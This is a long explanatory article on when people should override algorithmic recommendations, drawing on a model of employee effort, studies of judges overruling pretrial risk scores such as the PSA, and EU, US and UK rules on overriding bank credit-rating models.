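The employee's effort does depend on who has authority. Suppose the employee gains b from their own preferred option and βb from the organisation's, with β at most 1. An employee with authority who finds the answer gets b instead of a chance E of getting βb, so the benefit of finding it is (1 − Eβ)b. If the AI has authority, the employee's discovery matters only when the AI has found nothing, and the benefit shrinks to (1 − E)b. The better the AI, the stronger the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it.

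An invented case shows the size of the effect. The AI finds the answer 70% of the time, the best project is worth 100 to the organisation, and the employee's favourite is worth 90. The employee values the organisation's favourite half as much as their own (b = 1, β = 0.5), and effort e lowers their payoff by 0.625e².

| Arrangement | Chance that the employee finds the answer | Expected value to the organisation |
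|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 72.0 |
| AI decides | 24% | 76.5 |
| Employee decides | 52% | 80.4 |
| AI decides, if effort had stayed at 52% | 52% | 84.0 |

The organisation does better by letting the employee decide, even though the employee finds the answer less often than the AI and chooses a slightly worse project. If the employee kept searching as hard after losing authority, the organisation would gain 3.6 by taking it away. But the employee then searches less than half as hard, so the organisation loses 3.9.

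The result depends on the employee wanting roughly what the organisation wants. With these numbers, the AI should decide if the employee's favourite is worth less than about 81 to the organisation. In the model, a better AI can also be bad for the organisation. An AI that found the answer only one time in five would reduce the total to 70.4 even with the employee deciding, compared with 72 with no AI, because the employee would rely on the weak AI. Athey and colleagues also describe cases in which an organisation should choose an AI whose recommendations the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid them.

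The argument is theoretical, and it assumes that each side can prove what it has found. A buyer can pass on a supplier's figures, but an inspector can't easily prove a feeling about seafood restaurants. If Boston's inspectors were mostly applying rules of thumb, their authority was producing little new information, and the argument gives little reason to leave it with them.

For the car-parts buyers the argument is much stronger, and the first experiment can't settle it. The retailer still honoured their vetoes in some stores, so they had a reason to keep asking suppliers about new parts. The 5.77% loss therefore came from vetoes by buyers who still had some power. A retailer that ended the vetoes permanently might gain about that much at first, then find after a year or two that nobody was asking suppliers about new parts. George Mason University describes a division of authority that might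 avoid this, in which the buyers choose which products the company carries and the algorithm decides how to distribute them among the stores.

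## Bail decisions: judges who overrule a risk score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides how the defendant will wait for trial. The judge may accept a promise to return to court, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or demand money as security, which keeps people who can't pay in jail. No court has convicted the defendant yet, so the decision should depend on forecasts of whether the defendant will come back to court and whether police will arrest them for something new in the meantime. Many courts give the judge a statistical estimate of both, often with a recommendation. The judge can reject the recommendation, and signs the order either way.

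Judges often reject a risk assessment's recommendation. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports research from John Jay College on New York City, where the official assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that recommendation about half the time for non-violent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones.

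Boston's restaurant inspectors also ignored much of the advice they got, but their decisions are easier to check than a judge's. A city can still inspect a restaurant they skipped, while a court can't find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known tools. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid scientists to build it. They worked from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and then tested the result on another 500,000, according to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports courts using the tool.

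The assessment starts with nine facts from official records. The initiative's leaflet *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists them: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, past convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent offences, failures to appear in court in the past two years, older failures to appear, and any past sentence to incarceration. The list does not include race or gender.

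Software converts these facts into points and adds them into three scores. Two of them, for failure to appear and for a new arrest, run from 1 to 6. The third is a flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. A pending charge counts towards all three, while a missed hearing from more than two years ago counts towards only one. The initiative's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand or combine them into one number. The report must also show the nine facts, so a judge can see what produced a high score.

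Each jurisdiction draws up its own table for turning the scores into a recommendation, as the initiative's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes. A grid matches each pair of scores for failure to appear and new arrest to a level of release, and a list sets out the conditions for each level. For example, suppose a defendant scores 4 for failure to appear and 3 for new arrest. A county with staff to supervise people might assign that pair of scores to release with monthly check-ins, while a neighbouring county with no such staff and a stricter view of missed hearings might assign it to cash bail. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, write that the table "incorporates local circumstances and values".

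The PSA's baseline recommendation is therefore part forecast and part policy. Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that many different recommendations are compatible with the same prediction. A judge may depart from the recommendation because they think the defendant is safer than the score suggests, which requires some private information about the defendant, as in the broken-leg case. Or the judge may accept the forecast but think the county is too strict. That judge needs no special information but is overruling a committee's policy, and it is much less obvious that one judge should be free to do so.

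The forecast itself leaves plenty of room for improvement. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which a standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means, roughly, that if one defendant went on to miss court or get arrested and another didn't, the tool would give the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

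### Nobody sees what the jailed would have done

In August 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay, and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay (2025) tells his story in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Nobody can say whether the bail was a mistake, because nobody could observe whether he would have attended his hearings if released.

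Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The label is the outcome being predicted, here misconduct before trial, and the judge's decisions determine which labels can be observed. Similarly, a bank can't observe whether the loan applicants it turns down would have repaid.

An invented example shows how much the unknown outcomes of jailed defendants can confuse a comparison between a judge and a tool. The tool would release 80 of 100 defendants. The judge also releases 80, but only 70 of them are people the tool would have released. Of those 70, 14 miss court or are arrested again, as do 4 of the 10 the judge released against the tool's advice, so the judge's misconduct rate is 18 out of 80, or 22.5%. The tool's rate depends on the 10 people it would have released but the judge jailed. If all 10 would have behaved, the tool's rate is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%. If none would have,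 it is 24 out of 80, or 30%. The judge could therefore be much worse than the tool or much better, and the records can't show which.

Leaving out the jailed defendants doesn't help, because the judge may have had good reasons to jail those 10, just as Boston's inspectors may have had good reasons to skip restaurants.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, is the most detailed attempt to get round this problem. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city used its own tool, not the PSA. This tool produced two scores from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for anyone with the top score for new criminal activity. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to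 detain.

The city also let pretrial services officers flag a case for deviation from the algorithm's recommendation, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Officers could also note aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim or witness. The flag and the notes went into a report that the judge usually read before the hearing. Hearings took place by video link and generally lasted less than five minutes.

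The researchers began by separating two reasons for an override. A judge may simply want to release more people, or fewer, than the algorithm's designers did. Or the judge may disagree about who is risky. Only the second reason says anything about skill at prediction, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the comparison was with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest scores. In symbols, if judge *j* has a release rate R and a misconduct rate M among the people released, the measure is

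Δ = M(judge *j*) − M(algorithm at release rate R).

A positive Δ means that the judge's disagreements with the algorithm made things worse.

The term for the algorithm can't be calculated directly because of selective labels: misconduct is observed only for defendants whom judges released. To estimate it, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which in effect randomly assigned judges to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Among defendants with scores below a given cut-off, one judge might release 80%, another 90%, and a few nearly all. Because random assignment made the judges' caseloads similar, the researchers could plot each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate for this group, fit a line through the points, and use it to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs.

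At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than a lottery with the same release rate would have, though this figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. Among the people judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but jailing 17% of defendants did not visibly lower the misconduct rate among the rest.

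The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They may still have had other aims, such as preventing violence while tolerating missed hearings, but the results barely changed when the researchers counted only new violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The method also depends on how far the researchers extend the line. When they extended it only to the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed nothing about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

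### What the better judges knew

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, which illustrates the earlier point that an override rate reveals little about a reviewer. Experience, gender, party and a law degree did not predict who would do well. Only a background in police work did, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

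To find out why one group did better, the researchers modeled each group's habits using the information the algorithm also had. If the judges had followed these habits mechanically, both groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rates. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their habits would have, while the other judges' decisions led to more. Something outside the algorithm's data was therefore improving the first group's decisions and worsening the second's.

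A survey of 28 of the judges suggests that the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford to pay, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts, especially race. In the court records, the weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, even though those factors did predict misconduct.

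After a hearing for somebody arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, judges also became 5.4 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants over the next four shifts. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, and the better judges' release rate didn't noticeably change.

The better judges may also have changed what defendants did, as well as predicting it, if supervision gets people to court. These judges set money bail less often and made more use of supervision and of drug and alcohol conditions. The distinction hardly matters to a city that only wants less misconduct, but it matters to anyone who hopes to improve the algorithm by giving it the facts the judges had. Knowing that a defendant drinks heavily won't help much if the judge succeeded by ordering treatment.

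An administrator who wanted only the best 10% of judges to keep the power to override would have trouble identifying them reliably, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise, even with hundreds of cases each. The difference in skill does seem to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

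Results from Dane County, Wisconsin, suggest the opposite. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial that randomised whether the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation. The judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond" (release on a promise to return). The interim data cover 943 cases without the PSA and 948 with it.

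Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often, in about 75% of cases instead of 70%. But the share of defendants given cash bail stayed at about 25%, and the rate of mistaken decisions did not change. When the outcome was failure to appear or a new violent offence, following the PSA's recommendation alone would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, with or without the PSA. In particular, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved without bail. The researchers also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse too, but models have improved so much since 2024 that this result is now mostly of historical interest.

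Randomisation gets round part of the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 cases are randomly assigned to have the PSA and 1,000 to go without it. The number of people who would behave if released, N, is unknown but should be about the same in both groups. If 600 people in one group received a signature bond and behaved, then N − 600 received cash bail needlessly. If the figure in the other group is 620, then N − 620 did. The second group has 20 fewer needless cash bails, whatever N is. Bad releases can be observed directly, so the researchers could measure the difference in both kinds of mistake between judges with the PSA and judges without it.

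They could not measure the PSA alone as precisely, because the PSA alone did not decide bail for any group of defendants. Instead, they calculated the best and worst results the data allowed. For failure to appear and for new violent offences, even the PSA's best possible result was worse than the judge's.

The rate at which judges rejected recommendations can't explain the contrast with the mid-Atlantic city. Based on the trial's counts, judges who saw the PSA rejected about 48% of its recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond, close to the 54% and 12% in the other city.

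### Utah, and what bail would change

The same research group ran a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges there made the first decision without a hearing. They looked at the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history they chose to search for. In about half the cases, chosen at random, they also looked at the PSA.

In Utah, the judges were harsher than the PSA. When they couldn't see its recommendation, they imposed cash bail where it would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases. When they could see it, the figure was 46.1%. Of the people the PSA would have recommended releasing, judges released about 20% without seeing the recommendation and about 28% when they could see it.

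Some of the raw figures seem to support the judges' decisions. In the group without the PSA, 9.8% of defendants were arrested again within two years when the PSA recommended release and the judge didn't set cash bail. The rate was 14.0% when the PSA recommended release but the judge set cash bail. The judges may have spotted people who were riskier than their scores indicated. But bail may also have made some defendants more likely to offend, for instance because they lost a job while in jail. A risk score can't show which explanation is right because it estimates only what will happen if the court does nothing.

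Imai and colleagues therefore propose "triage scores", which also depend on what each possible decision would change. The simplest version has two decisions and four kinds of defendant.

| Kind of defendant | Arrested again if released? | Arrested again under cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary risk score puts the preventable and the hopeless together, since both would offend if released, although bail prevents a crime only in preventable cases. Let p₀ be the chance of a new arrest after release and p₁ the chance under cash bail. The difference p₀ − p₁ equals the probability that the defendant is a preventable case minus the probability of a backlash. If a court values each avoided arrest at 1 and puts the harm of imposing bail at c, then bail is worth it only if

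p₀ − p₁ > c.

Suppose c is 0.1. One defendant's risk is 40% if released and 35% under bail, and another's is 25% if released and 10% under bail. The first has the higher risk score, but bail makes sense only for the second.

This is a simple case of the idea, which also lets a court treat jailing somebody who would have been safe as a special harm. The idea is hard to apply because nobody ever sees the same defendant both released and held. In Utah the researchers had all the information the judges had, including the officers' statements, so they could argue that defendants who received different decisions were comparable after adjusting for it. That would be a much bolder assumption in a court with live hearings. The paper offers a framework and doesn't build a score for courts to use. A court that wanted one would have to put numbers on the harm of a new arrest and of a needless week in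 jail, so the baseline would contain even more of the policy.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The city's own | PSA with a local table | PSA with a local table |
| Who was harsher | About equal | The PSA | The judges |
| What judges worked from | A written report, before a short video hearing | A first-appearance hearing | Paper files |
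| How researchers dealt with missing outcomes | Near-random assignment of judges | Random provision of the PSA | Random provision of the PSA, plus the judges' full files |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. In Dane County, the error rate gave equal weight to a needless cash bail and a release that went wrong. By that standard, cash bail is right only for defendants who are more likely than not to misbehave, and few are.

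Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released. A lenient county demands bail from the 10 with the highest scores, of whom 4 would have misbehaved, so it makes 6 needless bail demands and 16 bad releases, or 22 errors. A strict county uses the same scores but demands bail from the top 30, of whom 10 would have misbehaved, so it makes 20 needless bail demands and 10 bad releases, or 30 errors. Yet only 14% of the people the strict county releases misbehave, compared with 18% in the lenient county. The mid-Atlantic method would show no difference in skill between the counties, because it compares decisions at the same release rate and both counties rank defendants identically.

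In Dane County the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and judges imposed it in about 25%. The PSA's poor performance may therefore be due to the county's table as much as to the forecasts. Testing whether the judges were better at spotting risk would require comparing them with a version of the PSA that recommended bail in only 25% of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues also allow for other weights, so a county that put far more weight on preventing new violence than on avoiding needless bail could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

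The studies also compared different things. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had the algorithm's advice, so that study can't show whether the advice helped. It shows only that following the advice would have worked better than what most judges did with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review similarly distinguishes between whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether it improves their decisions. They conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

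Judges in Dane County may have been better, or may have learned more from seeing the defendant, but the research doesn't settle this. The share of judges who do badly also depends on how they are tested. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this estimate is a minimum and concerns errors in how judges use a defendant's known characteristics, it is compatible with 90% of judges elsewhere doing worse than an algorithm. None of this justifies a general rule that judges should follow or ignore the score, so a court would need to test its own judges against its own table.

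### Cover for the person who signs

A court with good evidence for its algorithm might let it decide if accuracy were all that mattered. Imai (2025), in a lecture on the Dane County trial, gave a reason institutions don't: "we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable". But having to answer for a bail decision also changes the decision, and does so unevenly. When a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is visible and the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, but nobody can identify the mistake when a judge jails someone harmless.

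Kentucky provides a rare chance to see how a recommendation affects judges' bail decisions, because the state added one in 2011 without changing how it scored defendants. Judges had long received a risk level for each defendant. The version used in 2011 assigned points based on twelve questions, such as 7 for a new charge while another case was pending and 2 for lacking a verified local address of at least a year. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and judges saw the level but not the total. In the spring of 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. In June, a new law recommended no money bail for low and moderate risk defendants and made no recommendation for high risk ones.

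Albright compared cases on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, before and after the law. Defendants with 13 points are nearly as risky as those with 14, but only those with 13 gained a recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before, so part of any change could come from the forecast rather than the recommendation. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest. The adjusted increase in decisions without money bail was 30% to 40% for cases near the line. Such decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though judges can't have learned anything new from a "low risk" label in those cases.

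If judges already had the forecasts, something else must have changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is liability, since a judge who follows the legislature's recommendation to release a defendant can share the blame with the legislature if the release goes badly. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because judges might also have complied out of respect for the law. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, describes a closely related effect, in which a recommendation becomes the default and people are reluctant to depart from it. An earlier draft of Albright's paper (2024) also found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded to it less. Those judges may have responded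 less because the recommendation offered less political protection where they worked.

The reform affected release rates less than it affected the use of money bail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% after the reform, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Many defendants had already been paying bail to get out, so dropping it saved them money without changing whether they were released.

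Judges can also use a risk score as cover for harsher decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and there was little change in misconduct by defendants. Voters' attention therefore made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions. This is unsurprising if voters hear only about releases that go wrong, because rejecting advice to detain is then the riskiest thing a judge can do before polling day.

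A court that wants judges to release more low-risk defendants can therefore relieve some of the pressure on judges by giving them a recommendation. But some of the responsibility then moves to whoever wrote the recommendation. In Kentucky that was the legislature, and voters can remove its members. For the PSA it is whoever filled in the local grid, and a defendant held based on that grid may have trouble finding out who that was.

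## Bank credit ratings: rules for overriding a model

European banking law is clearer than a county's bail table about who is responsible for a decision. A bank that uses its own models to work out how much capital it needs must record who may override them, who approved each override and how the affected borrowers later performed.

*Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) describes the usual process for rating a company. A statistical model turns facts about the borrower, such as ratios from its accounts, into a score. The bank then uses a table to convert the score into one of a small number of grades, which becomes the proposed rating. A credit expert or committee accepts or replaces the proposed rating, and must write down the reason for replacing it. The proposed rating is the baseline recommendation, and a different final rating is an override.

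Each grade has its own probability of default (PD), the share of its borrowers that the bank expects to default within a year. The PD goes into a formula for the bank's minimum capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses on its loans. For a corporate loan, the formula works roughly like this:

capital = share of the loan lost in a default × (PD in a terrible year − average PD) × adjustment for the loan's length.

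A terrible year is one so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. Suppose a packaging company wants to borrow €10 million for two and a half years, and the bank would lose 40% of the loan in a default. If the company's probability of default (PD) is 1%, the formula gives a terrible-year PD of 14.0% and a maturity adjustment of 1.26, so the bank needs about €660,000 of capital. If the PD is 3%, the terrible-year PD is 22.5% and the adjustment is 1.17, so the bank needs about €910,000.

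One change of grade can therefore alter the requirement by a quarter of a million euros, which gives the bank a motive to make overrides that lower it. Tasche, who worked for the UK's financial regulator at the time, warns that banks can misuse overrides to hide how risky a borrower or a whole portfolio is.

### Article 172(3)

Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, quoted in full on a European Banking Authority page, applies to banks whose supervisors let them use internal ratings. The bank must state in writing when staff may use their judgement to change the model's inputs or result, and who must approve the changes. It must document each override and the staff responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans perform, including a separate analysis for each person who overrides ratings. The EU revised the regulation in 2024, but the amending law on EUR-Lex changes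 only the first paragraph of Article 172, so these duties still apply.

The reference to inputs matters because a manager can change a rating without visibly disagreeing with the model. If the manager raises the value of a borrower's factory before the model runs, the model produces a better grade and the manager accepts it. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) studied ratings at a large American bank where managers could make such changes, but the changes did not appear in the data. Correcting an input can be good practice, as it was for the car-parts merchants who adjusted demand forecasts, but the correction still needs to be recorded.

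The model's proposed grade for the packaging company, based on last year's accounts, has a 1% PD. An analyst then learns that the company's largest customer, which buys 40% of its output, has given notice. The analyst proposes the 3% grade, attaches the customer's letter and selects a reason code, a standard label such as "event after the accounts". A credit officer who earns nothing from the loan checks the letter and approves the change. The bank records both grades, the code and both names. Because of the 3% grade, the bank needs €250,000 more capital for the loan, so it may charge more interest or decide not to lend.

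A year later, the bank reviews all its overrides with that code. Suppose it had moved 400 borrowers from the 1% grade to the 3% grade. About 4 of them should have defaulted if the model was right, and about 12 if the analysts were. If 11 defaulted, the analysts' reason was probably good. The bank can learn almost nothing from the packaging company's outcome alone.

Judging each person separately is harder because defaults are so rare. Suppose two officers each approve 50 overrides. The first officer's borrowers each have a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, and the second's each have a 4% chance because that officer is worse at spotting trouble. The first officer has a 36% chance of seeing no defaults that year, and the second has a 13% chance. The bank might need several years of records to tell them apart. Researchers had similar trouble identifying the best bail judges from hundreds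 of cases each.

The EBA's page answers a question from a bank, which described two usual grounds for an override. The first is that the analyst has relevant information that the model doesn't use, as with the lost customer. The second is that the model uses the information, but the analyst thinks it should have a different weight in this case. The second ground is weaker, for the reason the broken-leg example suggests.

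Overrides can also change a grade's default rate. If the model puts 900 borrowers in a grade and 9 of them default, the rate is 1%. If staff upgrade another 100 borrowers into that grade and 6 of them default, the rate for the whole grade is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. A bank that counted only the model's own assignments would keep using 1% and hold too little capital. The EBA therefore tells banks to include overridden borrowers when they calculate each grade's PD.

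The bank that asked the question objected that this is impossible for a new model, because nobody has overridden it yet, and that overrides of the old model may make no sense under the new one. The EBA answered that the bank should use the historical grades where possible. Where they are missing or no longer suitable, the bank must make an adjustment and add a margin to its estimates for the uncertainty.

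### How many overrides are too many?

Some banks restrict overrides in advance. According to Tasche, they may forbid changes to the best grades, where the differences are too fine for a person to judge, or require an override to move the borrower by more than one grade. Some allow only downgrades, which removes the temptation to raise grades to save capital but prevents the bank from correcting the model when it grades a sound company too low.

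Supervisors also watch how often banks override. EBA guidelines excerpted in the Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* tell banks to monitor override rates, improve a model that attracts many overrides, and compare the model's performance before and after overrides. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes further in *Input and Output Overrides*, which requires limits on the frequency and size of overrides and requires a bank to recalibrate or replace a model that its staff override often and by a lot.

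Tasche offers a way to set such a limit. First, merge all the grades into two groups, safe and risky. Then count every default in the safe group and every survivor in the risky group as an error. The share of errors is the model's "natural error rate", and overrides should not exceed it. Its size depends on the accuracy ratio, AR, which is the chance that a random defaulter scored worse than a random survivor minus the chance of the reverse. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the natural error rate is

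ε = Φ(−Φ⁻¹((AR + 1)/2) / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An accuracy ratio of 0.5 gives a limit of 31.7%, and a ratio of 0.8 gives 18.2%. A better model gets a tighter limit.

The limit is very generous, though. Suppose a bank has 10,000 borrowers, 1% of whom default, and a model with an accuracy ratio of 0.8. The formula allows about 1,820 overrides. Of the errors behind that figure, 18 are defaults in the safe group and about 1,800 are companies in the risky group that survived. Most of those companies were not misrated, since about 96% of the risky group survives. Tasche calls the rate an upper bound partly because nobody can reliably identify most of these errors in advance. A bank that exceeds the limit should investigate, but staying below it is no evidence that the overrides are good.

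In lending decisions, the direction of an override affects what the bank can learn from it. The Open Risk Manual uses "high-side override" for rejecting an applicant whom the system would accept. Accepting an applicant whom the system would reject is usually called a low-side override. The bank sees how low-side overrides turn out because it makes those loans, but it can't see whether the applicants rejected in high-side overrides would have repaid, which is known as the selective labels problem.

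A review based only on defaults will therefore push officers towards rejecting people, much as the fear of blame pushes judges towards detention. The bank could reduce this problem by approving a small random sample of the applicants its officers wanted to reject, if it was willing to absorb the losses from defaults. Overrides of corporate grades are easier to judge, because a bank often keeps lending to a company after downgrading it.

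### Whether overrides improve ratings

Banks have to analyse their overrides but seem to publish little of that work. Harding and Vasconcelos studied 37,449 ratings of 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. Managers often changed the model's grade, usually to a riskier one, and sometimes moved a borrower from 7 to 13 on a 15-point scale. The changes depended partly on which manager did the rating. Programs trained on the bank's internal data reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, relying mainly on financial figures and less on softer information such as management quality.

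This suggests that the bank could move much of its managers' judgement into the baseline. But a program that copies managers will also copy their mistakes, and the researchers did not test whether the overrides predicted default. They had only 359 defaults, and the bank often renegotiated loans before they went bad. Tasche quotes a study by Brown and colleagues, which found that loan officers' widespread use of discretion may not have made ratings more accurate. Most of the banks in that study were not subject to the international rules on internal ratings, so their overrides may have had weaker controls.

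Experiments with other kinds of lending give mixed results. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with a credit-scoring company whose clients made monthly credit decisions. Half of the clients, chosen at random, received a slider for adjusting the machine's score. According to *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), departures from the recommended credit line were followed by bigger sales orders and larger falls in late payment.

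In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment at a large American car lender, algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which are the loans a bank would be most inclined to send to a person. However, the experiment compared an algorithm with a human process, so it doesn't show what happens when a person can correct the algorithm.

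Incentives may explain part of the difference. The gap in the car-loan experiment was widest around lending thresholds where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of small-business loans at a Chinese lender, found that loan officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when soft information mattered more, and less when their interests diverged from the lender's. The bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied separated loan officers from rating managers to avoid such conflicts. It judged loan officers by how many deals they made and rating managers by how much risk the bank took on. That separation probably improves the quality of overrides more than limiting their number does.

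### Checking the baseline

A bank also needs someone to check the model itself. In the United States, the standard guidance on "model risk management" was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. On April 17, 2026, these two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the other documents withdrawn at the same time, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

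The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means that people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made should examine a model throughout its life. Validators look at how the model works and compare its predictions with what happened, generally starting before the bank first uses it. The bank then keeps monitoring the model in case the bank's customers or markets change. If the model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the comparison with outcomes tests that judgement too.

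The guidance discusses adjustments to a model's output but never uses the word "override", and it has no equivalent of the EU's requirement to track results by person. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also has much less legal force, since regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. European supervisors have moved in the other direction. The ECB (2025), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, refined its expectations for validation and clarified what senior managers must do before a bank applies for approval of an internal model.

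SR 26-2 covers other kinds of AI but leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their general risk management for those two. If a language model summarises the packaging company's file and omits the customer's letter, the analyst may never propose an override, yet the guidance applies only to the scoring model. The agencies said they would ask banks for information about their use of AI, but that request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

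### A senior manager who answers for the process

The UK introduced its Senior Managers regime for banks in 2016, after a financial crisis for which few executives had faced any penalty. Regulators must approve the people in a bank's most senior roles, and each of these managers has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can sanction a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

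Under the regime, the person accountable to regulators ranks well above the person who signs each loan. If the packaging company's bank were British, the credit officer would answer to the bank for approving the downgrade, while a senior manager, probably the chief risk officer, would answer to regulators for the rating system. The senior manager would not need to have seen the company's file. Validation reports and override records would help show that the manager had taken reasonable steps.

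What would count as reasonable steps is less clear for newer kinds of AI. In January 2026, a British parliamentary committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on the accountability it expects for harm from AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought it did little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

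### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, questioned human-in-the-loop as a safeguard for generative AI (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). According to the article's opening paragraph, they reasoned that having a person check individual outputs is not enough, so a bank should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have done before it adopted the technology.

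Banks had made a similar argument at Bank of England roundtables, whose summary appeared in February. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) quotes the summary as saying that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as AI agents spread. The banks wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They have a financial interest in this, since reviewers and validators cost money, but they are right that nobody can properly review thousands of decisions an hour, and a person given that job will end up approving decisions without checking them.

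The argument is much weaker for corporate ratings. A bank usually rates a company about once a year, and a decision on a €10 million loan can wait while somebody reads a letter. With a senior manager responsible for the whole process, the bank would still not have known that the packaging company had lost its largest customer.

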